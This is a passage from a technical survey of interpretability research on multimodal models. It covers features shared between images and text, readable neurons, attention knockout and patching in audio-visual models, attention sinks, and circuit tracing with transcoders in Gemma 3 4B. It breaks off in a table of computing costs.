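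The difference matters when editing a vector. Dhimoïla and colleagues took the image vector of a ruby and added the vector for the text "is not red but blue", hoping to get one that represents a sapphire. Adding the full text vector gave a result unlike the vectors of real images. Adding only the text's shared features kept the result much closer to them. On a scale where lower is more realistic, the six models scored between 0.86 and 0.99 with the full text vector and between 0.61 and 0.77 with only the shared features.

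### Inside language models

Dhimoïla and colleagues caution that their results on paired encoders may not carry over to models that generate text. In a model like LLaVA, visual and text tokens pass through the same layers, which could make them more alike. Krojer and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that this happens to some extent, although some visual tokens became readable only after a component shared by the visual tokens was removed.

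Lanza and colleagues examined 5,000 features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B and classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The other 2,107 had no clear concept. They counted a feature as multimodal if its visual and textual names had a similarity of at least 0.8 according to both CLIP and ALIGN, another paired encoder.

The result depends heavily on that threshold. Only 249 features had both a visual and a textual name. Of these, 223 (90%) counted as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, and only 23 (9%) did at 0.9. The method would also miss a shared feature whose visual examples were hard to name, because it considered only features with recognizable examples in both modalities.

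Liao and colleagues investigated whether messy visual features could hide concepts that images and text share. They trained one SAE on both image patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, its features scored 0.869 for monosemanticity on text but only 0.492 on images. For example, in one picture, a feature for a park bench was also active on the grass.

An ordinary SAE treats each patch separately, although neighbouring patches often show the same object. Liao and colleagues therefore grouped patches that were close together and attended to one another, and added two terms to the loss. The first is group sparsity. For a table $Z$ with a row for each patch and a column for each feature, its general form is

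$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \sum_j \sqrt{\sum_i Z_{ij}^2}$$

If one feature covers two patches of a dog with a strength of 1 each, the term is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If a different feature covers each patch, it is 2, so the term favours using one feature for the whole dog. The other term, exclusive sparsity, squares the total strength of each feature and adds up the results. One feature active in two separate regions gives $(1+1)^2 = 4$, while two features with one region each give $1 + 1 = 2$. This discourages a feature for a bench from also activating on the grass.

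At layer 15, the overlap between features and the objects they seemed to represent rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the SAE still reproduced over 99% of the variance. Although both terms apply only to images, the visual and textual descriptions of features also became about 3% more consistent on average. This supports the idea that some of the apparent separation comes from the SAE rather than the model. But the gain is small, and Qwen models both wrote the descriptions and judged their consistency.

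Anthropic found clearer examples of shared concepts, though it used drawings made of text rather than photographs. Its researchers gave Claude models smiley faces drawn with keyboard characters and faces written in SVG, a code for drawing shapes, after removing any comments that might have named the parts. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same feature was active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the "@" that stood for an eye in a keyboard drawing, and for the circle that drew an eye in SVG.

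The feature depended on context. An "@" alone didn't activate it, but an "@" after the lines that formed the top of a head did. When the researchers moved the code for an eye in front of the code for the face, the activation disappeared, because the model processes text in order and the face code hadn't appeared yet. Similar features responded to the SVG code for a dog's mouth and nose.

Steering some of these features can also change a drawing. Lowering a "smile" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the smile in a new SVG face into a frown, with a straight mouth at intermediate strength. Steering the same feature also turned a keyboard smiley into a frown. Features linked to producing a word worked better for steering than features that only recognized a shape.

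All these drawings reach the model as text tokens, without passing through an image encoder or projector. The experiments show that a language model can have one concept for very different written forms, but the modality gap between photographs and text doesn't arise here. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, comparable to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### The case for individual neurons

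All of these studies use a second network to find features, so their results depend on how that network was trained. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this step may be unnecessary because most individual neurons are already readable. Cammarata uses "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of an MLP layer, so Pach and colleagues' low scores for the numbers in CLIP's activations don't contradict the argument.

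Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable.

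Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to neurons that start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known example from image models, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron responded to a V shape found in both.

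Other work supports parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's activations as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

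Even if each neuron is readable, explaining a single token might involve far too many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons per layer in the selected expert networks of one model, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

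Other critics object to the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because knowing what a neuron mainly does is much less than knowing how millions of neurons work together.

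The figures above come from image classifiers and from language models working on text, so they don't show whether a neuron in a multimodal model responds to both a photograph of a dog and the word "dog". The neurons that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP answer this only partly, because all their inputs were images. Testing it would be fairly simple in an open model such as Gemma 3. An MLP neuron's output is its activation times a fixed vector, so if a photograph and a word activate the same neuron with the same sign, its output has the same direction both times. The result wouldn't depend on how an SAE was trained.

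A neuron active for both the photograph and the word would still need careful interpretation, because it might only make the output "dog" more likely, without representing anything else the two have in common. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the output "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John.

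## Tracing how images and sound reach the answer

Understanding a neuron or feature, even perfectly, explains only one place in the model. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how information got from the image or audio to the position where the answer forms. Only attention moves information between positions, so there are few possible routes. The information can go directly from the visual and audio tokens to the answer position, or it can go first to the words of the question and then, in a later layer, to the answer position.

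Two studies from 2026 traced these routes mainly in the same open model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, and reached different conclusions. Both relied on blocking attention between chosen tokens, so their disagreement is partly about what that method can show.

### Blocking attention between tokens

In attention knockout, a researcher chooses a set of source tokens, such as all the audio tokens, and a set of target tokens, such as the words of the question, and stops the targets from attending to the sources. This requires only a small change, because the model already adds a mask $M$ to its attention scores to keep words from attending to later ones:

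$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im})}$$

Setting $M_{ij} = -\infty$ for each blocked pair of target $i$ and source $j$ makes the weight $a_{ij}$ zero. This knockout also increases the target's remaining weights, because they must still sum to 1. For example, if a word's attention weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the third token raises the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375.

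Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the same information can get through in the next layer. Researchers therefore block a window of several neighbouring layers and slide it through the model. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, tried windows of 1 to 11 layers on the 36-layer Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. They chose seven layers, because windows of one or three gave small, noisy effects and a window of 11 made the location of the effect less precise.

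They measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.54, $\Delta p$ is −0.06/0.60, or −10%. For questions about what someone in a video says, the researchers found a drop of about this size when they blocked the question's words from attending to the video. With one video frame per second instead of two, the drop was only 4.2%, probably because there was less visual information to lose.

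A large drop shows that the model needed the link. A change near zero is harder to interpret, because the same information may have taken another route.

### Replacing activations

Activation patching, used in the earlier example of the green lighthouse, gives more direct evidence of what a model uses. The researcher saves the activations from a clean run on the original input, then does a corrupted run on an altered input that changes the answer. A third run repeats the corrupted one with some activations replaced by the saved ones. If the original answer comes back, those saved activations carried information that the answer depends on.

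The result is often a fraction of the full difference between the first two runs:

$$r = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the clean run's answer. For example, a model might answer "puppy" with a probability of 0.9 for a photo of a puppy and 0.1 for a photo of a goat. If patching one layer raises the second figure to 0.7, then $r$ is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

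A patch can cover a whole layer or a single token. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) patches one text token at a time to find where sound information enters a prompt, such as at the words "male" and "female" in a question about the speaker.

Images are hard to alter cleanly. In a sentence, a researcher can replace one word with another of the same length and leave the rest alone, but no single pixel or token in a photograph stands for "puppy". Researchers have often added random noise to the visual tokens instead, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still does this, with enough noise to reduce accuracy to chance. Because noisy tokens are unlike anything the model normally receives, the experiment may show which parts of the model recover well from noise rather than which parts it uses for photographs.

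Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, proposed NOTICE, a method using pairs of images that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on BLIP, an earlier vision-language model. Patching pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers when they corrupted the input with matched images, but only to those in the last layer when they used noise. In BLIP, pairs made with an image generator (for instance, moving a man from sand to a chair) gave a pattern very similar to that from real photographs.

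Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the matched images partly because studies of text models had also found the middle layers important. This is reasonable, but multimodal models could differ from text models in which layers matter. The pairs are also imperfect, since the two animals lie on different grass in different light. Some questions allow a cleaner comparison. To study left and right in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) flipped each photograph horizontally, which reverses the answer but keeps the same objects.

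In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the slow progress of interpretability in multimodal models to a lack of good methods for corrupting images. This supports the view that the tools came late, at least for causal experiments.

Patching can also show when a model stops relying on its image tokens. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models blurred, noisy or dark photographs that led to wrong answers, then replaced the visual tokens with those from the undamaged versions. This often corrected the answer in early layers but mostly stopped working after a certain layer, which varied between models, presumably because the text tokens had already taken up the damaged information. In the five models where they also used probes and the logit lens, the visual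 tokens were still readable after that point, so content can remain readable in a token even when changing it no longer affects the answer.

### Sounds that are missing from the description

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, investigated whether models describe the soundtrack of a video or guess the sounds from the picture. Sound and picture usually match, so a model that ignored the soundtrack could still do well. The researchers used 250 videos with their original sound and 250 with sound from another video, chosen to be as unrelated to the picture as possible. In one mismatched video, the picture shows a bird on a wire, while the soundtrack contains a man talking, running water and tapping.

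Qwen2.5-Omni 3B was prompted to describe what it saw and heard in videos with original or swapped sound. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored how faithfully each description matched people's captions of the sound. Its scores agreed well with human ratings of 200 descriptions (rank correlation 0.82). Average fidelity was 60% for the original videos and 23% for those with swapped sound.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to the audio tokens. It returned words such as "keyboard", "horse" and "drill", some of them in Chinese, and the same kind of judge scored these words at 61.4%. Much of the sound content was therefore present in the model but missing from its descriptions. Two other models showed similar gaps. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% for the logit lens words and 22.1% for its descriptions, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

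The percentages aren't fully comparable, however, because the score for the lens measures how many of the real sounds appear among its words, while a description also loses points for inventing sounds. The lens's words became meaningful mainly in the last five layers, which could be too late for the audio tokens to affect the answer if Qwen2.5-Omni resembles the models that Bhutani and colleagues tested. The same information may have been available earlier in a form the lens couldn't read.

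To find where the sound was lost, Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the generated words from attending to either the audio or the video, nine layers at a time. For videos with swapped sound, they used the prompt "describe what you hear". Blocking the audio in the final layers lowered fidelity by up to about half, while blocking the video there raised it by about half. They concluded that both kinds of information reach the description mainly in deep layers, where vision suppresses sound.

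The improvement is the most convincing part of this evidence, because damaging the model would be unlikely to improve its descriptions of sound. But the claim that fidelity approached its level for ordinary videos is doubtful, because raising 23% by half gives about 35%, well below 60%. The starting score may have been different with the narrower prompt, though.

### Comparing the model with its vision-language base

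Selvakumar and colleagues also investigated where the preference for vision comes from. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its base model and which accepts images and video but no sound. Qwen2.5-Omni first generated a description of the audio. At each token, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the video, the prompt and the description so far, and recorded its probabilities for the next token.

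The researchers compared the two sets of probabilities using the KL divergence, a measure of difference also used in the distillation loss. It was 0.4, which they consider low. They also checked how highly Qwen2.5-VL, which received no sound, ranked the tokens that Qwen2.5-Omni had chosen. Among tokens describing sounds, 66.1% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice and 19.3% were its second or third, so about 85% were in its top three.

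One video shows a helicopter over a city, but its soundtrack contains a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", using words that Qwen2.5-VL also ranked first. It also mentioned a child speaking, using words that Qwen2.5-VL did not rank as likely.

The 85% probably understates the contribution of sound. The comparison included the videos with original sound, where the same word often fits both the picture and the soundtrack. Qwen2.5-VL also received everything written so far, and almost any language model would predict "crying" after "the sound of a baby". A stricter test would use only the videos with swapped sound and only the first word that identifies each sound.

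Similarity also doesn't show that one model inherited the preference from the other, since training on similar data could produce it separately in each. InternOmni is a better test of inheritance because its developers started from the weights of InternVL, a vision-language model. Of the tokens InternOmni used to describe sounds, 70.6% were InternVL's first choice, and the KL divergence between the two models was 0.46. This is consistent with inheritance, but InternOmni's later training could have reinforced the same preference. Selvakumar and colleagues say only that the bias could come from the base model or from training data dominated by images and video.

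### Attention sinks

Selvakumar and colleagues also measured how much of the generated words' attention went to audio and to video. The share going to audio was 40–50% in the first few layers, then fell almost to zero, while the share going to video rose to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. This seems to support their conclusion, but Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that attention of this kind can be misleading.

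When the same model answered multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos, the last token's attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high through the final layer. Most of that attention went to a few visual tokens that were attention sinks, usually the first token of a frame.

The usual explanation for sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and during training it comes to fall on a few tokens that add little to the result. In text models, the sink is often the first token. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) also found a sink at the first token in models that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements, and found others at prompt tokens and at the markers around the audio and video.

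Sinks are fairly easy to recognize because a few numbers in their activations are extremely large. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a test that divides the largest of these numbers by the typical size of all $D$ numbers in the activation $x$:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{\max_{k \in \mathcal{S}} |x_k|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m^2}}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is a small set of dimensions known to be large in sinks. The threshold is 20. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a token at the threshold has one number that accounts for $20^2/4096$, or about 10%, of the squared length. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the visual sinks peaked in the same three dimensions as the sink in the system prompt.

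Visual sinks also seem to have little to do with what a picture shows. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that more than 90% of them lay in the background. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that they were nearly identical across images, with cosine similarity above 0.95 even before the language model's first layer.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested whether the late attention mattered by blocking it from layer 31 onwards.

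| Attention blocked in the last five layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24% |
| From the last token to video | 42.24% |
| From all text to video | 42.31% |
| From all text to video and audio | 42.52% |

The model did just as well without this attention, so an attention map alone can't show what a model used. The map contains the weights $a_{ij}$, but a token contributes $a_{ij}v_j$, and a large weight is of little use if the value vector $v_j$ contains nothing relevant to the answer.

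Accuracy is a rather blunt measure for this test, because guessing among four options would score 25%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 42% would mean that it knew only about 23% of them and that nearly half of its correct answers were lucky. Blocking attention probably wouldn't change how often guesses are right. Still, a second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers deleted all the video and audio tokens after layer 26, and all the question text except the option letters after layer 29. Accuracy on 1,047 questions from another test, WorldSense, went from 45.75% to 46.23%.

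Blocking the question from attending to the video or audio in the middle layers lowered the probability of the answer, and the size of the drop depended on which of the two the question required. Blocking the last token from attending to the question in later layers also lowered it. But blocking the last token from attending to both the video and audio changed almost nothing. Suharitdamrong and colleagues concluded that information goes from the video and audio to the question, and from there to the answer. Within the question, most of this information went to the letter of the correct option.

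The question may have this role mainly because it comes after the video. In another test, the prompt contained several images or sound clips, then the question, then a reference item to match with one of them. The reference item, rather than the question, passed the combined information on to the last token. Information also flowed from the images or clips through the option letters.

### Why the conclusions differ

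The two studies used the same main model, but almost everything else was different.

| | Selvakumar and colleagues | Suharitdamrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Free description | Multiple choice |
| Sound | Swapped in half of the videos | Original |
| Knockouts | Generated words to video or audio | Several links, including those to and from the question |
| Window | 9 layers | 7 layers |
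| Measure | Fidelity, scored by a model | Probability of a correctly chosen letter |
| Main route | Directly to the description, in deep layers | Through the question, from the middle layers |

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent use of video in deep layers may be attention to sinks, though they accept that descriptions and multiple-choice answers could use different routes. Sinks could explain the attention percentages, but they don't easily explain the knockout results. When Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the video in the final layers, descriptions of the picture in videos with swapped sound became about 40% less faithful. Blocking links that carried nothing useful shouldn't have such a large effect. Sinks could explain part of the improvement in descriptions of sound, because blocking them would increase the weights on other tokens, including audio.

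The difference in tasks seems the more likely explanation. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so the model can collect evidence about each one at the question's tokens before it answers. A prompt like "Describe what you hear" gives no such list, and the model needs new details throughout a long description.

Salazar and colleagues found a similar difference in models that take in images. In Qwen3-VL-4B, they patched activations between pictures with different answers. When an open prompt asked what object was in the picture, patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer, so the answer came directly from the visual tokens. When the prompt listed possible answers, patching the text tokens had a substantial effect. For questions about the relative positions of two objects, the information passed through the text tokens with either kind of prompt.

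Their experiments also show that a knockout can miss a route the model normally uses. For open questions about objects, they blocked the last token from attending to the image in every layer. Accuracy on simple shapes didn't change, even though patching had shown that the model normally used this direct route. The model could fall back on the text tokens, which also contained the information. Similarly, the small effect of blocking video and audio from the last token in Qwen2.5-Omni doesn't prove that the direct route is normally unused. Suharitdamrong and colleagues propose patching as a next step.

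There is also evidence for a direct route when models generate descriptions. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) splits the logit of each generated word (its score before conversion to a probability) into contributions from the video, the audio, the prompt and the words already written. For words naming the source of a sound, such as "baby", video tokens supplied 41% of the total in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio tokens 5% and the prompt 8%. The prompt would presumably have a larger share if most visual information passed through it. But these figures combine all layers, so they don't show whether the direct route runs mainly through the deep ones. A token can also carry information picked up from other tokens.

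Cascone and colleagues swapped soundtracks too. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event in the soundtrack in 28 of 50 descriptions. Audio tokens contributed an average of 5.90 logit units to the words for these events, and video tokens contributed 0.00. So when the model mentioned the sound, the word depended on the soundtrack. The picture may mainly affect whether the model mentions the sound.

In one of their results, the video compensated for missing sound. When they replaced the soundtrack with silence, the audio contribution to source words fell by 0.66 units, but the video contribution rose by 0.69, so the total hardly changed. Someone who measured only the output would have concluded that the sound made no difference. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, silence even raised the average logit of the original words, so removing a sound isn't always a neutral change.

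### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The best test would give one model the same set of videos with swapped sound in two tasks, one asking it to describe the sound freely and the other asking it to choose between the real sound and the one suggested by the picture. Both tasks could then be scored by the difference between the logits of the two sounds, using words in the description and option letters in the multiple-choice version.

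The researcher would stop the question and the generated words, in separate tests, from attending to the video at every depth, and would test the sinks apart from the other visual tokens. If vision suppresses sound in deep layers generally, blocking the ordinary visual tokens there should favour the real sound in both tasks. If the late attention goes only to sinks, blocking those tokens should have little effect in either task, while stopping the question from attending to the video in the middle layers should help. If the route depends on the task, blocking in late layers should matter for descriptions but not for multiple choice.

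The researcher would also need to use patching, because of the fallback routes. They could run the same soundtrack with a different picture, transfer the activations of the visual tokens, the question or the words already generated, and see which transfers change the answer.

In *Devils in Question Relay*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have already done part of this with Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. They asked the model about either the sound or the picture when the other could mislead it. For example, a video might show a piano while the soundtrack contains only speech. The model correctly identified whether a question was about the sound or the picture in 99.85% of cases, so misunderstanding the question wasn't the main problem.

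When the misleading source caused a wrong answer, the researchers blocked that source from either the question or the position where the answer begins. Blocking it from the question raised the correct answer's logit more at every layer they tested. This supports the idea that information reaches the answer through the question even when sound and picture conflict. However, the question has many tokens and the answer position is only one, so blocking the source from the question also removes many more links.

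Based on this finding, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the activations of the question tokens in VideoLLaMA2 to favour the relevant source. Accuracy on questions where the picture could mislead the model rose from 71.8% to 87.3%.

The comparison between the two knockouts covered only layers 10 to 20 and the start of short answers. It didn't include the final layers or longer descriptions, where Selvakumar and colleagues found the strongest interference from vision. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that when VideoLLaMA 2 was asked whether a sound and a picture matched, its answer settled late, at around layer 25. But the information behind that answer could have reached the question much earlier, so this result fits either account.

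## Building a circuit that explains one answer

Knockouts and patching can show that information passed from a photograph to the words of a question, but not what the model computed from it along the way. Circuit tracing is meant to identify these intermediate steps by linking features into a circuit that accounts for one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the current form of the method, which researchers at Anthropic developed on text models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the software, and Yang and colleagues extended it to images for their February 2026 study of Gemma 3 4B.

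### Replacing each MLP with a transcoder

MLPs are the main obstacle to linking features across layers. Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 hidden neurons, and an SAE feature before the MLP can affect a feature after it through thousands of these neurons at once. The size of the effect also changes with the input, so a link measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by training a sparse stand-in for the MLP, called a transcoder. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

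$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

This is nearly the same as an SAE, but an SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder has to produce what the MLP would compute from it. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. If feature $i$ comes before feature $j$ at the same position, its direct contribution to $j$ is

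$$z_i \,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can learn something about a feature without running the model on any input. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector with the input vector of every vocabulary entry. The best matches included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Polish surnames. Visual tokens have no such vocabulary, so researchers have to infer what a visual feature means from example images.

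Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind test on a small text model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 MLPs, using 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. They kept only the 48 strongest features at each token instead of using the penalty in the formula above. With an expansion factor of 64 and a width of 2,560, each transcoder has about 164,000 features, for a total of 5.6 million.

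A transcoder never matches its MLP perfectly. The difference is the error term,

$$e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

which enters the circuit as a node of its own. If the MLP adds 5.0 in some direction and the transcoder adds 4.2, the error node supplies the other 0.8. This keeps the totals correct, but it explains nothing, because an error node has outgoing links and no incoming ones. A path traced back to an error node stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, which it refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

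Yang and colleagues measured the error as the fraction of variance unexplained. It was lower in every layer for transcoders trained on images and text than for those trained on text alone. They take this as a sign that visual information makes the model's representations easier to explain. That conclusion is doubtful because they scored each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on. The lower error may only mean that visual tokens are easier to reconstruct than words, perhaps because neighbouring image patches are so similar.

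### Attributions between features

Even with the transcoders in place, a feature's effect on a later one depends on the attention weights and on normalization, a step that rescales each activation. Both vary with the input. Yang and colleagues therefore run the model once on the prompt and freeze these quantities at the values they had in that run. Every remaining link between features is then a simple multiplication. The attribution from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ is

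$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J_{s \to t}\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and the matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how a change at the source reaches the target through the frozen attention and the direct connections between layers. Because $J$ includes attention, a feature at a visual token can have a link to a feature at a word.

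The input to a target feature, before its ReLU, is the sum of its incoming attributions, apart from constants:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a "lighthouse" feature receives input from four nodes.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tower" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "stripes" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "tree" | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| error node | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

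According to the graph, the total would fall to 1.0 without "tower". This could be wrong for the real model, because removing "tower" might also change the attention weights. A different photograph would also change the attention weights, so each attribution graph explains only one prompt.

### From a graph to a circuit

A full graph is far too large to read. With 48 active features at each of 256 visual tokens in 34 layers, one photograph alone produces about 418,000 feature nodes. Pruning keeps those with the most influence on the answer, including influence through intermediate nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the attributions, rescale them so that the links into each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $N$. The total influence over paths of every length is

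$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $N^2$ covers paths of two links, $N^3$ paths of three, and so on. Yang and colleagues add nodes until they account for 80% of the influence and links until they account for 98%, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features.

This ranking puts image and text features on one scale, which may favour one modality. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports such a bias in a different attribution method and corrects it by measuring each token against the average for its own modality.

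People then label the surviving features. Yang and colleagues looked up the examples that activated each feature most among 28,000 images and 10,000 text passages. When a feature was active on a word, they could read the word. For a visual token, they multiplied together attention matrices from the encoder's last layers to map the image regions the token may have drawn on. General examples weren't always enough. In a graph for a photograph of a sea otter, the features became much easier to name after the researchers added 30 more sea otter pictures.

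Finally, they merged features with similar roles into groups and added up the attributions between groups. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand too, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. In one of their examples, a small research model was completing an acronym, and three of its features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so they treated the three features as one.

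Labels can be wrong even when the subject is simple. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition problem. Researchers can't check a feature for otters this thoroughly because no complete set of otter photographs exists.

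### Changing Mars to Earth

An intervention tests whether the circuit affects the answer. To move a feature from its current strength $z$ to a chosen value $v$, Yang and colleagues change the activation at that position by

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\, d$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. They traced the prompt "This is the planet" once with a picture of Mars and once with a picture of Earth. Then they ran the Mars picture again, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the visual features they had found in the Earth circuit. The later features changed to ones related to Earth, and so did the answer.

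The changed answer alone is limited evidence for the circuit, because strong Earth features might produce the word "Earth" even if the links in the graph were wrong. The change in the later features is more informative, because the graph predicts which of them should respond. But the researchers judged the results by inspection, and they intervened in the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues intervened in the original model, which is a better test of how that model works.

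### What the circuits contained

In the Mars circuit, a general visual feature for planets led to more specific ones and then to a feature that combined the planet's appearance with the word "Mars". Planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. The sea otter picture activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs.

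Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only from about layer 20 of 34. This seems to conflict with Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens resemble text as soon as they enter a language model. Both could be true, since a visual token could resemble a word overall while the MLPs still process the two with different features. The layer 20 boundary is also approximate. In an addition problem, Yang and colleagues found features for small numbers in lower layers and suggested that simple concepts may combine earlier. They give no counts by layer, and they found early layers the hardest to interpret, so they may have missed some combined features there.

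**Adding pictured numbers.** When the picture showed an unfinished sum such as 1 + 2, visual features for "3" became active in the middle layers, although the picture contained no 3. Other visual features represented ranges of digits, much like features found earlier in text models. The model therefore seems to do part of the addition with visual features. In higher layers, the circuit also contained non-visual features for mathematical operations, which may do the rest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they find it difficult to separate features that do the calculation from those that only represent its result. A good next test would be to suppress the visual "3" features while leaving the others active.

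The model answered five when shown a hand with six fingers. The circuit led from the image to visual features for a hand, then to features for the number five, then to the answer. The model apparently recognized a hand and gave the usual number of fingers. It has features that could help with counting, including one for groups of three objects, but none appeared in this graph. The model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 1 and 7.

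The cause is less clear than the path. The paper's main text describes stronger features for hands suppressing features for six, but its appendix reports that the researchers found no features for six in the graph. Their absence doesn't settle the cause, because attribution graphs normally show only active features. The encoder may have failed to record the extra finger, or the language model may not have used that information. A probe trained on the visual tokens of five-fingered and six-fingered hands could help distinguish these explanations.

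### What one circuit costs

Yang and colleagues report enough detail to estimate the computing cost on H100s, a type of data-centre GPU.

| Step | GPU-hours | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
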